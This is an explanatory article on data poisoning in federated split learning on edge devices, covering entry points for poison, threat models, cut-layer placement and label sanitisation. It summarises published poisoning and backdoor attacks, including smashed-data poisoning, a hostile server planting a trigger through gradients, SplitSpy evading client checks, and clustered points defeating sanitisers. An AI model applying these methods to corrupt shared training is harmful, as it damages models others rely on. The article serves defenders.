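# Defending federated split learning on edge devices against data poisoning

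## How federated split learning works on edge devices, and where poison enters

Federated split learning is a method for training one neural network on data that stays on many small devices, such as phones, wearables and sensors. Each device, or client, runs the first few layers of the network on its own data. A server runs the remaining layers, and a second server averages the clients' copies of the first layers into one. The raw data never leaves the devices, which protects privacy but also means nobody else can check it. A hostile client can damage the shared network by feeding false data into the training or falsifying anything else it sends, an attack that researchers call poisoning.

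### Federated learning and split learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for phones, whose photos and typed messages make good training material but are too private to collect. In each round a server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains the whole model on its own examples, and the server takes a weighted average of the results:

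$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ returns, and $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds out of $n$ in total. A formula that merges many models or gradients into one is called an aggregation rule, and this weighted mean is the simplest. Averaging the weights of neural networks is risky when they start from unrelated points. But when McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from the same random start on different data, the average of the two did better than either. This is why the server sends clients the current model at the start of every round. The drawback is that each device has to hold and train the full network.

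Split learning takes most of that load off the device. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) described it for hospitals that want to train a model together without pooling patient records. The network is divided at a chosen layer, called the cut layer. The client runs its data through the layers before the cut (the client model) and sends the output, known as smashed data, to a server. The server runs the layers after the cut (the server model), measures the error and works backwards to the cut. It then sends back the gradient, which describes how the error changes with each number in the smashed data, and the client uses it to adjust its own layers. With 100 clients training an image network called VGG on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each client needed 0.1548 teraflops of computing under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning,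 about 190 times as much. The drawback is that clients have to wait their turn, because only one works with the server at a time before passing its layers to the next.

### The combined method

*SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020; presented at the AAAI conference in 2022) combines split learning with federated learning. It divides the model between client and server, as in split learning, and it trains clients in parallel and averages their models, as in federated learning. A main server trains the server model on smashed data and labels. A federation server averages the client models, which takes little enough computation to run on a machine close to the devices.

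Their cost formulas show why this suits weak hardware, and when it doesn't. Let $|W|$ be the size of the full network, $\beta$ the fraction of it on the device, $p$ the number of training examples, $K$ the number of clients and $q$ the size of the smashed data for one example. A device stores only $\beta|W|$. In one pass over the data it sends and receives

$$\frac{2p}{K}\,q + 2\beta|W|$$

against $2|W|$ in federated learning. So the split method saves traffic only if $pq/K$ is smaller than $(1-\beta)|W|$, which favours large networks and many clients with little data each. The measurements of Vepakomma and colleagues for plain split learning fit this. With a ResNet image network and 100 clients, each client exchanged 6 GB, twice the federated figure of 3 GB; with 500 clients it exchanged 1.2 GB against 2.4.

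Training in parallel also means that clients don't have to wait their turn. In experiments by Thapa and colleagues, the combined method was four to six times faster than split learning with several clients. Those clients ran on cluster nodes with data-centre GPUs, so the ratio is informative but the absolute times are a poor guide to performance on a phone. *HASFL* (2025), a scheme for edge networks, gives a better idea of the intended scale. It simulates 20 devices with 1 to 2 teraflops each and an edge server with 20 teraflops.

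The combined method's accuracy was close to that of split learning and often somewhat below that of federated learning. VGG16 did not learn at all on CIFAR-10 under split learning or the combined method, though it reached about 67% test accuracy under federated learning. That experiment had no attacker, so a stalled run is not by itself a sign of poisoning.

### One training round

*MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023), a paper on attacks, describes a round much like the one below. Like many papers, it calls the client model the "bottom model" and the server model the "top model".

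1. Broadcast. The federation server sends the current client model, with weights $\theta_c$, to the clients.
2. Forward pass. Each client runs its examples $x$ through the client model $g$ and obtains smashed data $z = g_{\theta_c}(x)$.
3. Upload. The client sends $z$ and the matching labels $y$ to the main server.
4. Server update. The main server runs $z$ through the server model, compares the output with $y$, and computes two gradients of the error. It uses the gradient for its own weights $\theta_s$ to update the server model.
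5. Gradient return. The main server sends the gradient for $z$ back to the client, which finishes the backward pass and updates its copy of the client model.
6. Merging. Each client uploads its updated weights to the federation server, which applies the aggregation rule and starts the next round with the result.

The forward pass, upload, server update and gradient return usually repeat over many batches before a merger. In *HASFL*, a merger follows every 15 rounds of these steps.

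The main server receives smashed data and labels but not the client weights, while the federation server receives the client weights but no data or labels. This separation improves privacy, as Thapa and colleagues note, but it also prevents either server from rerunning a client's work to check the result. Their threat model does not require such a check because it assumes that clients behave honestly throughout training and can attack only by feeding misleading inputs to the finished model. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of robust integrity checks among the main limits of split learning in general.

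### Variants that change what a defender can do

Thapa and colleagues proposed two ways to update the server model. In SFLV1, the main server runs a parallel copy of the server model for each client and averages the copies. In SFLV2, it keeps a single server model and processes the clients' smashed data one client at a time, in random order, updating the model after each. In both versions, the federation server averages the client models. SFLV2 was more accurate in five of the seven pairings of dataset and network they tested, but about five points less accurate in the other two, both of which used AlexNet.

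The difference is larger for security than it looks from those numbers. With parallel copies, the main server holds a separate contribution from every client and can merge them with a more robust rule than the mean. When clients update a single server model in turn, the server has nothing to merge, and a poisoned batch changes the model before the next client's batch arrives. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, studied only the form without parallel copies. Wan and colleagues attacked a system whose main server merges gradients from all clients. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about how robust the method is, and this difference in setup may be part of the reason.

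Sequential split learning has no federation server. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) defends a version in which each client passes its trained layers directly to the next. Every client therefore starts from a different checkpoint, which makes the usual method of comparing clients' models to find outliers less reliable.

Their version is also U-shaped. The client holds the first and last layers, and the server holds the middle. The client computes the error, so the labels never leave the device. Hospitals may want this because a label can be a diagnosis. But the server then cannot check the labels, and false ones reach it only through the gradients the client sends back. Federated split learning can be U-shaped too, and Thapa and colleagues describe this form as the option without label sharing.

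In vertical split learning, each client holds different features of the same examples, and the server holds the labels. For example, one institution might know people's incomes and another their repayment records. Each client has its own client model, and the server joins the models' outputs, called embeddings here, into one input for the server model. The client models are not merged. Because clients don't have the labels, they can't falsify them, and an attacker who needs to know them must infer them.

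Papers call all of these "split learning", often without a qualifier. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the bare term for the vertical form, while Sheybani and colleagues use it mainly for the sequential U-shaped form. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) uses it for both sequential split learning and SplitFed. That paper also uses "SFL" to mean sequential federated learning, though elsewhere the abbreviation commonly means split federated learning. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) calls a network "vertically" partitioned when it is cut between layers, a usage unrelated to features.

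| Set-up | Labels | Client models | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated split learning, server merges over clients | Clients send them to the main server | Federation server merges them | Wan and colleagues |
| Federated split learning, one server model updated in turn | Clients send them to the main server | Federation server merges them | Khan and colleagues |
| Sequential U-shaped split learning | Stay on the device | Each client hands its layers to the next | Sheybani and colleagues |
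| Vertical split learning | Only the server has them | Each client keeps its own | Dou and colleagues |

The confusion makes defences harder to compare. SafeSplit, a defence for sequential U-shaped training, cannot run where clients train in parallel, so Dou and colleagues had to rebuild their own method for the U-shaped form before they could compare the two. It is worth checking who holds the labels and what, if anything, gets averaged before applying one paper's result to another system.

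### Four places where poison enters

During the round, a hostile client controls its inputs, labels, smashed data and weights. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) gives a formula for each, and *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) repeats the formulas almost unchanged.

Poisoned input data enters before the forward pass. The attacker replaces an example $x$ with

$$x' = x + \delta_x$$

and leaves its label alone. Everything afterwards can be honest computation. The device may run exactly the software it should, and the poison still reaches the server model through the smashed data and the client model through the returned gradient.

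Poisoned labels enter at the upload. With $C$ classes, the attacker sends

$$y' = (y + \delta_y) \bmod C$$

so that with ten digits and a shift of one, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The forward pass does not use labels. A client that falsifies only its labels therefore sends, at least in the first batch, the same smashed data as an honest client would, and the falsehood lies in the pairing. The main server then computes its error against the wrong answer, which corrupts both the update to the server model and the gradient it returns. Ismail and Shukla (2023), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, point out that no component of the system verifies the quality of the training data.

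Poisoned smashed data enters at the same upload, but after the client model has done its work:

$$z' = g_{\theta_c}(x) + \delta_z$$

This entry point has no counterpart in ordinary federated learning, and it gives a client influence over layers it never holds. In the attack by Wan and colleagues, the attacker computes the mean $\bar{z}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the hostile clients' smashed data for each label, then sends $0.05z + 0.95\bar{z} - 1.5s$ in place of the original $z$. The shift of 1.5 standard deviations is meant to be large enough to do harm and small enough to escape notice. Keeping 5% of the original prevents the poisoned points from being identical, which would make them easy to detect. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another attack, Smash Poisoning, which uses gradients from earlier rounds to push the smashed data in the direction that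 increases the error.

Poisoned weights enter at the merging step, when the client uploads

$$\theta' = \theta + \Delta_\theta$$

to the federation server. Khan and colleagues take the average of the clients' updates and shift it against the spread of those updates, as far as the aggregation rule will let through. Their attacker knows the honest clients' gradients, which makes this close to a worst case. The direct damage stops at the client model, so the position of the cut layer limits it.

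Papers also differ in what they call "data poisoning". *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) uses "model poisoning" only for direct changes to the weights and "data poisoning" only for changes to examples and labels. Xie and Lyu use "data poisoning attacks" for attacks at all four entry points, but also use "data poisoning" for poisoning of the input data alone.

An attacker can use several entry points at once, and four of them allow eleven combinations of two or more. Xie and Lyu tested three, each including smashed data. They trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ten clients of which two were hostile. These are the test accuracies with plain averaging and no defence:

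| Poison | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.9% |
| Input data | 10.1% |
| Labels | 79.2% |
| Smashed data | 96.9% |
| Weights | 44.7% |
| Input data and smashed data | 9.2% |
| Labels and smashed data | 64.8% |
| Weights and smashed data | 68.2% |

Random guessing among ten digits is correct 10 per cent of the time. Poisoning the smashed data alone did no harm, but it made the damage from false labels considerably worse. Combining it with poisoned weights seems to have reduced the damage, but that comparison is weak because the result for weights alone varied by almost 20 points between runs. The ranking depends on how strong a perturbation the experimenters chose at each point of attack, so it is not a general order of danger.

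Wan and colleagues found a clearer case of two attacks reinforcing each other. On CIFAR-10, with 20 hostile clients among 100 and median aggregation, poisoning the server model through smashed data lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and poisoning the client weights lowered it by 22.7. Doing both lowered it by 37.9 points, well above the sum of the two. They attribute the extra loss to misalignment between the client and server halves of the network. Under the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, the joint attack lowered accuracy by 33.0 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate losses, so the attacks did not reinforce each other there.

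Xie and colleagues argue that poison from any source tends to show up as an anomaly in the smashed data, which would make the main server the natural place to check for it. This is plausible for inputs, and for labels if the server examines each class separately, but less convincing for weights. A client can send correct smashed data throughout a round and then alter its weights just before uploading them to the other server. Xie and colleagues concede that hostile client models can still contaminate training through aggregation after the server has filtered the smashed data.

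### What the attacker wants

The broadest aim of a poisoning attack is to lower the model's overall accuracy. An attacker can try to do this by shuffling labels at random, which *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* calls untargeted label flipping. The usual measure is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy without the attack minus test accuracy with it, under the same defence. Another attacker may want errors only on chosen classes, and so relabels just those, for instance by marking every circle as a square. Overall accuracy may then fall only a little, because most classes are untouched.

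A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, is present. The attacker wants the model to work normally on all other inputs because, as Sheybani and colleagues explain, the clients can repeat the training if anyone notices the attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. Dou and colleagues ran a backdoor attack called VILLAIN on vertical split learning with CIFAR-10, using one hostile client out of four and poisoning 1% of the embeddings. Without a defence, the finished model still classified 84% of clean images correctly, and the attack success rate was 76%.

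Whatever the attacker's aim, results depend on the malicious fraction, the share of clients the attacker controls. Khan and colleagues use 20% by default, as do Wan and colleagues. Results also depend on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning they know the defence and design the poison to get past it.

Honest clients also complicate matters because their data is usually non-IID, meaning its distribution differs from client to client. One person may photograph dogs and another receipts. To simulate this, *HASFL* sorts the examples by label, cuts them into 40 pieces and gives each of its 20 devices two. Wan and colleagues instead draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven. They found that every attack they tried did more damage as the clients' data grew more uneven. Khan and colleagues reported the reverse, with stronger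 attacks on IID data, but their two cases also differed in dataset and network. Wan and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it varied only the distribution.

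## Choosing whom to distrust and where to cut the model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about which machines an attacker controls and what they can see and alter. The results a paper reports for a defence hold only under that paper's threat model. A defence that copes with two hostile clients in ten may fail against four, and no check on the server helps if the server itself is hostile. Anyone running a federated split learning system has to settle these assumptions before comparing defences. They also have to choose the position of the cut layer at this stage, because it determines how much of the network a hostile client holds.

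### Who is honest, and what a hostile client knows

Nearly all work on poisoning in federated split learning assumes honest servers. Khan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that large providers such as Google and Amazon run them. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025; preprint 2023) also assumes an honest main server. The assumption is reasonable when a company trains a model for its own product in its own data centre. It is weaker when the federation server is a small machine in a shop or clinic, where more people have access to it.

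*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sorts attackers who poison commercial federated learning by objective, knowledge and capability. It lists eight combinations for attackers who want to lower overall accuracy and treats only two as realistic. One attacker corrupts the data on a device once, before training, and never sees the model. The other breaks into the device, reads the model whenever the server selects that device, and makes new poisoned weights each time. The remaining six combinations make little practical sense. For example, an attacker who has broken into a device has no reason to stop at corrupting its data, and one who can't see the model can't adapt the poison to it.

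An attacker who hacks a phone in federated learning can see the whole model. In federated split learning, the attacker can see only the layers before the cut and the gradients returned for that phone's smashed data, which are the activations it sends to the server. But the attacker can also falsify the smashed data.

Papers differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. The attacker in Khan and colleagues sees the honest clients' gradients. The attacker in Wan and colleagues needs the honest clients' models, or a good estimate of them, because the formula for poisoned weights starts from the average of those models and uses the distances between them. Wan and colleagues still describe their assumptions as minimal, because the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule. The attacker in Zahir-Ismail and Shukla knows nothing about the network and only changes labels. *SLVR* (2025),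 a defence for ordinary federated learning, falls in between. Its hostile clients know the whole protocol and its settings but not the honest clients' data or updates. That is probably the best default for edge devices, because software on thousands of devices is hard to keep secret, but an attacker would need a second break-in to read other clients' uploads.

The threat model also includes the amount of poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues let a hostile client train on up to 100 times as much data as the average honest one, since a federated server can't observe how much data a client has. They found that capping each client's data was highly effective against data poisoning. Such a cap should be easier to enforce in federated split learning, where the main server receives smashed data for every example and can count the examples.

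### How many clients are hostile

Researchers disagree most about what fraction of clients to assume are malicious. Many defences require only that hostile clients be a minority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that a hostile majority can define what the server treats as normal behaviour. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), on backdoors in federated learning, comes close to that limit, with up to 8 hostile clients out of 20. *SLVR* describes a small malicious fraction, such as 10%, as standard.

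Studies of federated split learning usually assume that 20% of clients are malicious. Khan and colleagues call this figure practical in current deployments and give the example of hospitals that train a cancer detector together, some of them malicious. Wan and colleagues chose 20% to match earlier research, so their choice is not independent support for the figure.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think such figures are far too high for production systems. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only corrupts data and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices. Their example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a very large network of infected devices, or compromise a popular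 app. They would also have to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too, which the usual threat model excludes.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, at the fractions of hostile clients they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of three datasets when the server used a robust aggregation rule. Plain averaging also did fairly well. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% poisoned their model weights. The researchers attribute these small losses to sampling, since the server picks a few clients per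 round from a very large pool and most rounds therefore include no hostile client.

The result for plain averaging deserves some suspicion because the paper measures damage by the maximum accuracy the model reaches under attack, which can be high even if the model collapses later. The paper also notes that a single hostile client can wreck an averaged model by sending an enormous update. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are hostile, a given round has a 0.5% chance of including one, but over 1,000 rounds the chance that at least one gets in is above 99%. The experiments make a better case for a robust rule that needs little computation than for no rule. Norm-bounding, which shrinks oversized updates before averaging them, protected the model about as well as rules that need much more computation.

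Shejwalkar and Houmansadr co-wrote both the paper that calls compromising 20% of clients practical and the one that calls it unrealistic. The two positions are easier to reconcile when the percentages are converted to numbers of devices. In the 100-client system of Khan and colleagues, 20% is 20 phones, which would cost about $500 at the price above. Phones for a quarter of Gboard's installations would cost more than $6 billion. In the 20-device network that *HASFL* simulates, one compromised device is 5% of the total, and 0.01% would be less than one device.

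Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that poisoned weights are unlikely in small federations of up to 100 organisations, because the members have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. That may be true of banks, but it is a poor description of 100 cheap sensors in a warehouse, which could all have the same unpatched flaw. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator prevents Sybil attacks, in which one person enrols many fake clients, but the operator of an edge system with open enrolment may not.

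A defender can estimate the share of hostile clients by dividing the number of devices one attacker could buy, steal, infect or fake by the total number of clients. The result could easily be 5 to 20% for a small edge system and should be far below 1% for a phone keyboard. Several values are still worth testing, because damage can rise steeply between them. *XFED* (2026) simulated an attack on ordinary federated learning with 10,000 clients, 1% of them taking part in each round. Under a robust rule called SignGuard, the attack impact was 22.47 when 5% of clients were hostile and 73.22 when 20% were, and the higher share left the model nearly unusable.

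The share in a single round can also exceed the share overall. *DROP* (2025), a defence for federated learning, treats the number of hostile clients in a round as binomial, like the number of heads from a biased coin. If 20% of all clients are hostile and the server samples ten, more than two hostile clients turn up in about 32% of rounds. A trimmed mean that discards the two highest and two lowest values would then face more hostile clients than it allows for in almost a third of rounds. Let $\rho$ be the malicious fraction, below one half, and $C$ the number of clients sampled. The chance that hostile clients $M$ make up at least half of a round is bounded by

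$$P\left(M \ge \tfrac{C}{2}\right) \le \left(4\rho(1-\rho)\right)^{C/2}$$

For ten clients and $\rho = 0.2$, the bound is 10.7% and the exact probability is 3.3%. With 50 clients, the bound falls to about 1 in 70,000, so sampling more clients per round is itself a protection. The appendix of *DROP* gives one minus the right-hand side as a lower bound on this probability, which must be a mistake, since the probability for ten clients would then be at least 89%.

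### How the cut limits poisoned weights

Khan and colleagues started from the idea that an attacker who holds fewer weights has less room to hide harmful changes. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. They cut each network at three successive pooling layers, which shrink the image representation as it passes through. They also trained a small network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,550 users, with 100 users drawn at random in each round. The hostile clients altered only the weights they uploaded, tuning them to pass either the trimmed mean or the median, which takes the middle value of each weight. These are the accuracy drops, in percentage points:

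| Network and rule | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut | Plain federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 | 49.3 |
| AlexNet, median | 7.42 | 26.34 | 29.1 | 29.19 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 | 47 |
| VGG11, median | 6.81 | 36.92 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST network, trimmed mean | 0 | 2.3 | 8 | 18 |
| FEMNIST network, median | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8 |

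These numbers are best quoted from the paper's tables, which clearly show that the rise from 9.05 to 41.42 is for AlexNet. The paper's text reports that rise in a sentence about AlexNet but mislabels the cuts "VGG v1 to VGG v3".

On CIFAR-10, the abstract's simpler claim that poisoning lowers accuracy five times less in federated split learning than in federated learning is roughly right only at the shallow cut, where the ratios range from 3.2 to 5.8 across pairings of network and rule. For AlexNet under the trimmed mean, the ratio is 5.4 at the shallow cut, 1.7 at the middle cut and 1.2 at the deep cut. Under the median, accuracy drops almost exactly as much at the deep cut as in plain federated learning. A deep cut still saves the device some computing, but the split then adds almost no protection.

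FEMNIST looks better, with ratios of 7.8 and 5.0 at the middle cut and no loss at the shallow one, but the attack there was gentler. When Khan and colleagues used the same learning rate as on CIFAR-10 and poisoned every round, accuracy fell below 10%. For the figures in the table, they reduced the learning rate to a tenth and let several clean rounds pass before the attack began. The zeros at the shallow cut are therefore weak evidence that such a cut makes a small network immune.

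The shallow cut did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. Under the trimmed mean with no attack, VGG11 reached 75.68% at the shallow cut and 67% at the deep one, while AlexNet reached 63.05% and 61.71%. Khan and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so a difference as small as AlexNet's may be noise.

The protection also depends on how many clients are hostile. Accuracy began to slip with 2% of clients hostile and fell sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet with the middle cut did no better than chance. Splitting the model did slow the damage. Raising the hostile share from 10% to 15% increased AlexNet's accuracy loss under the trimmed mean by 4 points, compared with 11 points in federated learning.

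The reason the cut matters is less clear. Khan and colleagues attribute its effect to the number of weights the attacker can change. But a deeper cut also gives the attacker different layers, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Someone using a network with a very different distribution of weights can't rely on these results to choose a safe layer to cut at.

### Poison that crosses the cut

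The hostile clients in those experiments sent honest smashed data. Khan and colleagues named false smashed data as something to try next, and Wan and colleagues combined it with poisoned weights. They kept the same dataset and malicious fraction, and cut a network of five convolutional layers at the third. Besides the trimmed mean and the median, the tests included Krum, a rule that keeps the one client model closest to its neighbours. The last column has the attack from Khan and colleagues on the same system:

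| Rule | Smashed data only | Weights only | Both | Attack from Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.90 | 4.82 | 15.19 | 42.13 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.57 | 29.96 | 32.97 | 27.77 |
| Median | 5.56 | 22.66 | 37.86 | 30.78 |

The two kinds of poison reinforce each other under Krum, as they do under the median, and the joint drop in accuracy is about 42% larger than the sum of the separate drops. But smashed data isn't always the main danger. Khan and colleagues' attack, which alters only weights but assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule, cut accuracy under Krum from 52.13% to 10%, the level of random guessing. Wan and colleagues point out that attackers often won't know the rule, but a defender shouldn't count on that.

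Wan and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the fivefold claim, but they don't test it directly, because they compare attacks only within federated split learning and don't rerun plain federated learning. Their default cut, at the third of five convolutional layers, is also deeper than the shallow cuts for which the claim roughly holds. The measurements in the two papers agree fairly well. Under the trimmed mean, the older attack lowered accuracy by 27.77 points on their system, close to the 29.39 that Khan and colleagues found for AlexNet with the middle cut, though the networks differ. The newer paper does establish that tests with poisoned weights alone make the system look safer than it is. The joint attack lowered accuracy by about 5 points more than the older one under the trimmed mean and 7 more under the median.

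Wan and colleagues also moved the cut from the first convolutional layer to the fourth. Every attack they tested at these cuts did more damage as the cut went deeper, and the joint attack did the most at each position. So a shallow cut still helps when the attacker also falsifies smashed data. But they didn't repeat the smashed-data attack on its own at each cut. A shallower cut gives the server more layers trained on what clients send, and nobody has shown whether this increases the damage from falsified smashed data.

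False labels also cross the cut. At 20% hostile clients, they cost about 7 points under all three rules in the tests by Wan and colleagues. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla tested them with no defence at all, on MNIST with ten clients and on heartbeat recordings (ECG) with five. In their strongest attack, hostile clients give every example the same label. Test accuracy fell as follows:

| Data and client layers | No attack | 20% hostile | 40% hostile |
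|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 96.46% | 95.92% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 96.54% | 95.54% | 86.06% |
| ECG, 2 layers | 88.87% | 86.99% | 33.87% |
| ECG, 3 layers | 88.89% | 75% | 26.50% |

Their paper reports the relative drop in accuracy, while the other papers report the drop in percentage points. A fall from 88.87% to 33.87% is 55 points, but they report it as 61.89%, which makes the attack look worse. The percentages of hostile clients are coarse because there are only five clients, so going from 20% to 40% adds one hostile client.

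Per-class results in the preprint *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* show that, with the shallower cut, the poisoned ECG model assigned most heartbeats to a single class. It correctly identified 97% of the heartbeats in that class, but only about one in ten of the heartbeats it assigned to the class belonged there. Attacks that relabelled only one class reduced overall accuracy far less, by at most 13.4 points, which Zahir-Ismail and Shukla note makes them harder to notice.

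Zahir-Ismail and Shukla found that a deeper cut made the damage worse in all twelve of their comparisons, which covered three attacks, two datasets and two malicious fractions. They explain this as they would for poisoned weights, saying that more layers on the client give the attacker more of the model to tamper with. That explanation is less convincing here, because a client that only changes labels computes its weights honestly. The effect may instead arise because the cut determines which layers the federation server averages and which ones the main server trains. The experiments tested only two cuts per network and included no comparison with plain federated learning, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

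The way the main server updates its model also affects robustness to label flipping. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* reports a study by Gajbhiye and colleagues, who flipped labels in both versions of SplitFed. SFLV2, which uses a single server model, was much less robust than SFLV1, which uses parallel copies of it. An operator with enough server memory for the copies could therefore gain some protection without moving the cut.

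*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of attacks. It introduces Smash Poisoning and tests it on four datasets, alone and in combination with poisoned inputs, labels or weights. Most of the attacks, including poisoned weights alone and Smash Poisoning combined with poisoned weights or labels, either disrupted a model that had already converged or kept its accuracy down after the attack stopped. A threat model should therefore include clients that turn hostile late in training, and expelling them may not repair the model. The number of clients, the size of the network's bottleneck and the type of split all affected robustness. Well-chosen defences from federated learning reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

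### If the server is the attacker

*Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows how a hostile main server in sequential split learning with ten clients can plant a backdoor without the training images or client model it would usually need. The server gathers a small set of images similar to the training images and puts a white square on some of them as the trigger. It uses this set to train a shadow model, which imitates the client model and learns to encode the trigger. The server then manipulates the gradients it returns so that the real client model gradually learns to produce the same kind of smashed data as the shadow model.

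The attack success rate was 92.8% on MNIST with 500 images and 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with 2,500. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4.8 and 5.7 points, respectively. The same approach could plausibly work in federated split learning, where the main server also controls the gradients that clients receive, but Yu and colleagues did not test it there.

A dishonest main server would undo most of the defences meant for hostile clients, because it can skip its own checks. An honest federation server can't do much either, since every client gets gradients with the same bias and their models will tend to agree. The clients therefore have to do the checking. One method, designed against servers that try to reconstruct private data, is to send a few deliberately mislabelled examples and see whether the gradients react as they should. But *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes an attack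 called SplitSpy that evades this check. The server picks out the examples with unusually high error, returns honest gradients for those, and manipulates the rest.

A deeper cut also helps this attacker. Yu and colleagues cut a ResNet18 network either before or after its first residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut around them. The backdoor worked more often with the later cut on all four datasets, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.8% to 91.8%. They think the extra layers give the client more capacity to encode the trigger.

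### Where to cut

To limit poisoning, the device should hold as few layers as other constraints allow. This can help more than a better aggregation rule. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with AlexNet, switching from the trimmed mean to the median at the middle cut saved 3 points, while keeping the trimmed mean and moving to the shallow cut saved 20. The main drawback is weaker privacy, because smashed data from the first few layers still resembles the input and makes it easier to reconstruct.

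A shallow cut does not replace a robust aggregation rule. The 9.05-point drop was measured with the trimmed mean in place, and Khan and colleagues' tables include no results for plain averaging. With a deep cut, it is safest to plan for as much damage from poisoned weights as in ordinary federated learning, plus whatever the attacker can add through smashed data.

"Shallow" also depends on the network. The shallow cut was at the first pooling layer in AlexNet and the second in VGG11, and the drops at those two cuts differed by more than 5 points under the trimmed mean. A defender will learn more from attacking their own network at two or three cuts their devices can handle, poisoning weights and smashed data together, than from copying a layer number from a paper.

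## Cleaning data and labels before training

The earliest defence against poisoning is to clean the training data before the client model processes it. Label sanitisation does this by comparing each label with the labels of similar examples and replacing it if they disagree. Since the raw data never leaves the device, the cleaning has to run there. This suits cases where the device's owner is honest but someone else has corrupted the data, such as a clinic with careless annotators. It is a much weaker defence when the attacker controls the device.

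### Correcting a label by vote

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, described a simple version based on $k$ nearest neighbours. For each training example $i$, the algorithm finds the $k$ most similar other examples and collects their labels $N_i$. The new label is

$$y_i' = \begin{cases} \text{the most common label in } N_i & \text{if its share of } N_i \text{ is at least } \eta \\ y_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

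where the threshold $\eta$ lies between 0.5 and 1. An example has no vote on its own label.

Suppose a sensor records a machine's temperature and marks each reading as normal or faulty. The readings from 60 to 64 degrees are normal, and those at 80, 81, 82, 83 and 85 are faulty. Let $k$ be 3 and $\eta$ be 0.6, so two votes out of three are enough. Now suppose an attacker flips the label at 82 to "normal". Its three nearest neighbours, 80, 81 and 83, are all marked faulty, so the cleaner restores the true label. The false label also votes on the readings around it, but the true labels outvote it two to one each time.

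Now suppose the attacker flips 81, 82 and 83 together:

| Reading (all truly faulty) | One flip: before → after cleaning | Three flips: before → after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | faulty → faulty | faulty → normal |
| 81 | faulty → faulty | normal → normal |
| 82 | normal → faulty | normal → normal |
| 83 | faulty → faulty | normal → normal |
| 85 | faulty → faulty | faulty → normal |

The three false labels survive because each has two false labels among its three neighbours. The cleaner also overturns the true labels of the readings at 80 and 85, both by unanimous vote, so three errors become five. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because with $\eta = 1$ the cleaner would still leave the three flips in place and overturn the two true labels. A larger $k$ means the attacker must flip more labels, but with $k = 10$, seven flipped examples that are one another's nearest neighbours can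 still win the vote.

Clustering poisoned points can also defeat defences on real data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) placed poisoned points close together so that each looked normal to a detector that discards points far from their neighbours. Despite the defences, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Their attacker had more freedom than one who only flips labels, because it knew the test set and could invent new points, though a hostile device can also invent points.

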